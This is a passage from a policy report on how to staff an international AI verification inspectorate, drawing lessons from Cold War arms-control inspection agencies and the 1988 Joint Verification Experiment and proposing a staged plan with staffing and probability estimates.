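The agency was able to go from a presidential order to its first inspection in 24 weeks because the armed forces already employed most of the people it needed. Some of the first staff had served in missile units or as military attachés in Moscow, and many of the enlisted staff were Russian linguists. The services continued to train and pay them, as the U.S. Congress noted in a law about the agency. The State Department, the arms-control agency and the FBI each supplied a deputy director, and the FBI's nominee handled counterintelligence.

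Lajoie chose the team chiefs himself. Most had at least 15 years' service, an advanced degree and good Russian. He knew there would be no time for a full training program or detailed procedures, and later explained, "If I picked good people, I could just rely on their judgment." Meanwhile, American and Soviet officials met three times that spring and settled more than a hundred practical questions, including which cameras and measuring tools inspectors could bring.

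The practice inspections covered all 31 American sites listed in the treaty. Two of Lajoie's senior officers wanted to postpone them because some team chiefs were unavailable, but he refused. The teams spoke Russian throughout, and the staff at each base learned what a foreign inspection would be like. An AI inspectorate would similarly need Chinese-speaking engineers, because job logs and repair tickets in a Chinese data center may be in Chinese.

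The treaty allowed the United States to inspect 130 Soviet sites within 60 days. Each of the 20 teams had to cover six or seven sites, or about one every nine days. The agency sent out trained teams on time, but it was badly short of support and logistics staff, and people commonly worked 60 to 70 hours a week that spring. One officer had the job of persuading the services to release more linguists, missile specialists and administrators.

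Before the agency existed, officials argued about where to put it. They expected to need 200 inspectors, 200 escorts for Soviet visitors and 200 aircrew, and recruiting that many people seemed easier from inside an existing organization such as the Defense Nuclear Agency. Military leaders preferred a separate agency that could compete for money and staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They got one, and the Defense Nuclear Agency handled its logistics. The new agency had 241 people by the end of 1990 and over 840 by the end of 1996, after taking on several more treaties.

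A separate AI agency could copy the arrangement, with a defense or energy department as host and evaluators on loan from the institutes. Its first hires should be a director, experienced inspection leaders, hardware engineers and logistics staff. It would probably take longer than 24 weeks to start, and one to two years seems more realistic. Lajoie's inspectors had a finished treaty to work from, and they counted and measured missiles that many of them knew from their earlier jobs. No army has 200 people who have run large AI data centers, and a civilian agency cannot order an engineer to leave a chip company.

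Borrowing staff could also damage the institutes. The earlier pay example included 32 people with training experience. If the agency took all of them from AISI, the institute would lose almost a third of its technical staff. AISI might reasonably offer fewer people, or those it could most easily spare. If a separate body fails, the most likely reason is that it was set up but the people it needs stayed in their old jobs.

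### Joint teams before a treaty

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 let American and Soviet specialists work together while their governments were still arguing about how to verify the 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests. Soviet officials wanted to estimate the size of explosions from distant seismic readings. American officials said such estimates could be wrong by up to 100 percent and preferred to put a cable in a hole a few meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and scientists calculate the explosion's size from how fast the cable shortens. The cable method requires inspectors at the test site, which worried both militaries.

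Scientists compared data in Geneva in July 1986, and formal talks followed in November 1987. The two governments agreed to try both methods on one explosion in each country. They signed the agreement on May 30, 1988, but Soviet technicians had been working in Nevada since April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. By August, 45 Soviet staff were at the site. The first test took place on August 17, and the second took place in September at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan.

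The rules ran to 105 pages. Americans needed an invitation to enter the Soviet trailer camp, and each side could search the other's belongings. In July, Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in crates that three American team members had packed. The United States called it a misunderstanding but did not send the three back. Both delegations also included intelligence agents, according to the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004). The experiment continued despite these problems, partly because the governments had planned for distrust.

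Just before the first test, the two sides still preferred different methods, and they did not sign a verification protocol until June 1990. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, credits the joint work with making ratification possible. Better relations under Mikhail Gorbachev had made the experiment itself possible, so the two causes are hard to separate. Participants on both sides valued the personal contacts most, and those contacts led to years of cooperation between the countries' weapons laboratories.

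An AI version could have American and Chinese engineers bring their own power meters and network taps to the same hall. The host would run declared work and secretly add a training run, and each team would report what its equipment detected. Then they would repeat the experiment in the other country. American and Russian specialists later planned two similar exercises for the test-ban treaty. Russia would write the first scenario and play the inspected state, and then the two sides would swap roles.

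Several current proposals point in this direction. Panda and McKeon propose an exchange of verification experts and want technical work to begin even if the political opportunity seems remote. They also think nuclear and AI specialists should talk to each other more. This would cost little and might stop engineers from designing equipment that no diplomat could get a government to accept. But an exchange of experts does not produce inspectors by itself.

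Shih and colleagues discuss how the United States and China could do research that both would trust. They describe three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that public authorities and industry must be involved. Their paper, published in late November, is a small example of such cooperation. An existing dialogue between American and Chinese security experts informs official talks, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). That dialogue could help identify the first members of a joint team.

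Joint teams need the fewest people at the start, perhaps five engineers and an interpreter from each country. A national laboratory on each side could host them. In 1988, getting from formal talks to the first test took nine months, so a first AI exercise might take about a year once both leaders approved it. Agreeing on methods could easily take three years. The main danger is that one government cancels the project over an unrelated quarrel or because it thinks the visitors are spies. But such projects can be durable. According to the Federation of American Scientists, officials who met in December 1991 went on planning three-nation practice inspections in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed a week later.

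The delays in the table are estimates.

| Starting point | First hires | Host | Likely delay | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger institute | Hardware, data-center and forensic specialists; a treaty lawyer | AISI or a similar institute | Six to nine months for a team of ten | Other states reject its inspectors |
| Separate body | Director, inspection leaders, hardware engineers, logistics staff | Defense or energy department | One to two years before inspections | Other agencies keep their best people |
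| Joint teams | Five engineers and an interpreter from each state | A national laboratory in each state | About a year to a first exercise | A political dispute stops the work |

Enlarging an institute is the best way to begin research, because it needs nobody else's permission. For a treaty between the United States and China, a separate agency in each country would be a better employer of inspectors, and joint exercises would show whether each side accepts the other's methods. A treaty with many members would need an international employer, which would take longer to set up because governments would have to agree on its budget and staff rules. The IAEA, for example, carried out its first inspection five years after its founding.

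### An illustrative plan in four stages

Governments could begin some of this work before they agree on a treaty. Harack and colleagues argue that early research and policy work would make an agreement more likely by reducing its cost and easing security worries. The plan below is illustrative, and its times and sizes are guesses. An institute could run the first two stages, and a separate body should take over at the third.

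| Stage | Time | Test before the next stage | Use without a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills register | Months 1–6 | At least two people in every specialty can leave within a week | Finding experts for smuggling cases and AI incidents |
| Mock inspection | Months 7–18 | Inspectors find the planted violations, make no false accusations and take no secrets | Letting companies prove claims to customers and auditors |
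| Trained roster | Months 19–36 | Rival governments accept the people, and a team reaches a site with its equipment on time | Helping regulators check data centers |
| Permanent core | From year 4 | A treaty grants access, and the core has trained a class that passes an unannounced inspection | Research and training only |

An institute would keep a skills register of people in five specialties: hardware security, data centers, forensics, machine learning and supply chains. The register would record each person's languages, past employers, clearances and how soon their current employer could release them. Lawyers and interpreters could have a separate list.

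The institute would then call everyone on a date they did not expect. Suppose that each person is free with a probability of one in three, as in the earlier roster example. If a specialty has 13 people, the chance that at least two are free is

1 − (2/3)^13 − 13 × (1/3) × (2/3)^12 ≈ 96 percent.

The chance that all five specialties have at least two people free is only about 82 percent, so the institute should list extra people in the scarcest specialties. If only one person in five is free, each specialty needs 22 people on the list instead of 13 for about the same chance.

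A mock inspection would test whether the methods work in a data center with real customers, whereas the exercise described earlier was for training people. Finding a company to volunteer may not be hard. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company can credibly slow down alone. Britain did something similar around 1990, when it ran mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets.

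Lucid Computing's testbed is a good model for the rules. According to its paper *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the cluster does real work, Lucid does not see the attackers' plan in advance, and before testing begins, everyone agrees to publish the results. The first claim to test could be that the cluster ran only inference during a given period.

One successful visit would prove little. If inspectors find ten planted violations out of ten, the organizers can be 95 percent confident only that the true detection rate is above 74 percent, because

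0.74^10 ≈ 0.05.

Inspectors would have to find 29 out of 29 planted violations, or at least 45 out of 46, to show that their detection rate is above 90 percent. The organizers could plant five or six violations in each of several visits, as long as finding one did not help inspectors find the next. Even a perfect score would be little evidence that inspectors could detect a trick the organizers had not thought of.

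They should also include innocent faults. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every technical bug as cheating, and that tests should therefore identify the usual false alarms and their causes. Finally, the operator's security staff would check everything the inspectors took away, and inspectors who left with a customer's data would fail even if they had caught every violation.

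**Trained roster.** The people who did best in the first two stages would take a course and join a roster of perhaps 65. Before anyone pays for permanent staff, the separate body should send the names to several governments, including those of the United States and China. If any government would not accept at least two people in every specialty, the roster needs different people. The body would also call up a team without warning to see whether it could reach a distant site within six days, the limit in the test-ban treaty. Equipment may be the harder part of this test, since Lajoie's agency ran short of support staff before it ran short of inspectors.

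If no treaty followed, the roster's members would keep their ordinary jobs. National regulators and export-control agencies could still hire them for a few weeks to examine a server or a set of logs.

A **permanent core** of about 30 people would maintain the equipment, update the manual, train others and plan visits. It would cost around €6.7 million a year, based on the IAEA's cost per staff member. Most of the core should be experienced inspectors, instrument engineers, logistics staff and lawyers, because the roster can supply machine-learning engineers when the organization needs them. Without a treaty, the core would be the hardest stage to justify, and governments could reasonably stop at the roster.

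If governments signed a treaty, the organization could start with 100 of the 320 inspectors in the sizing example. Twenty teams of five could each visit ten of the 200 declared sites for eight days per site, which would take 80 working days, not counting travel. They could complete a first count of the chips in about four months while the core recruited and trained the rest of the inspectors.
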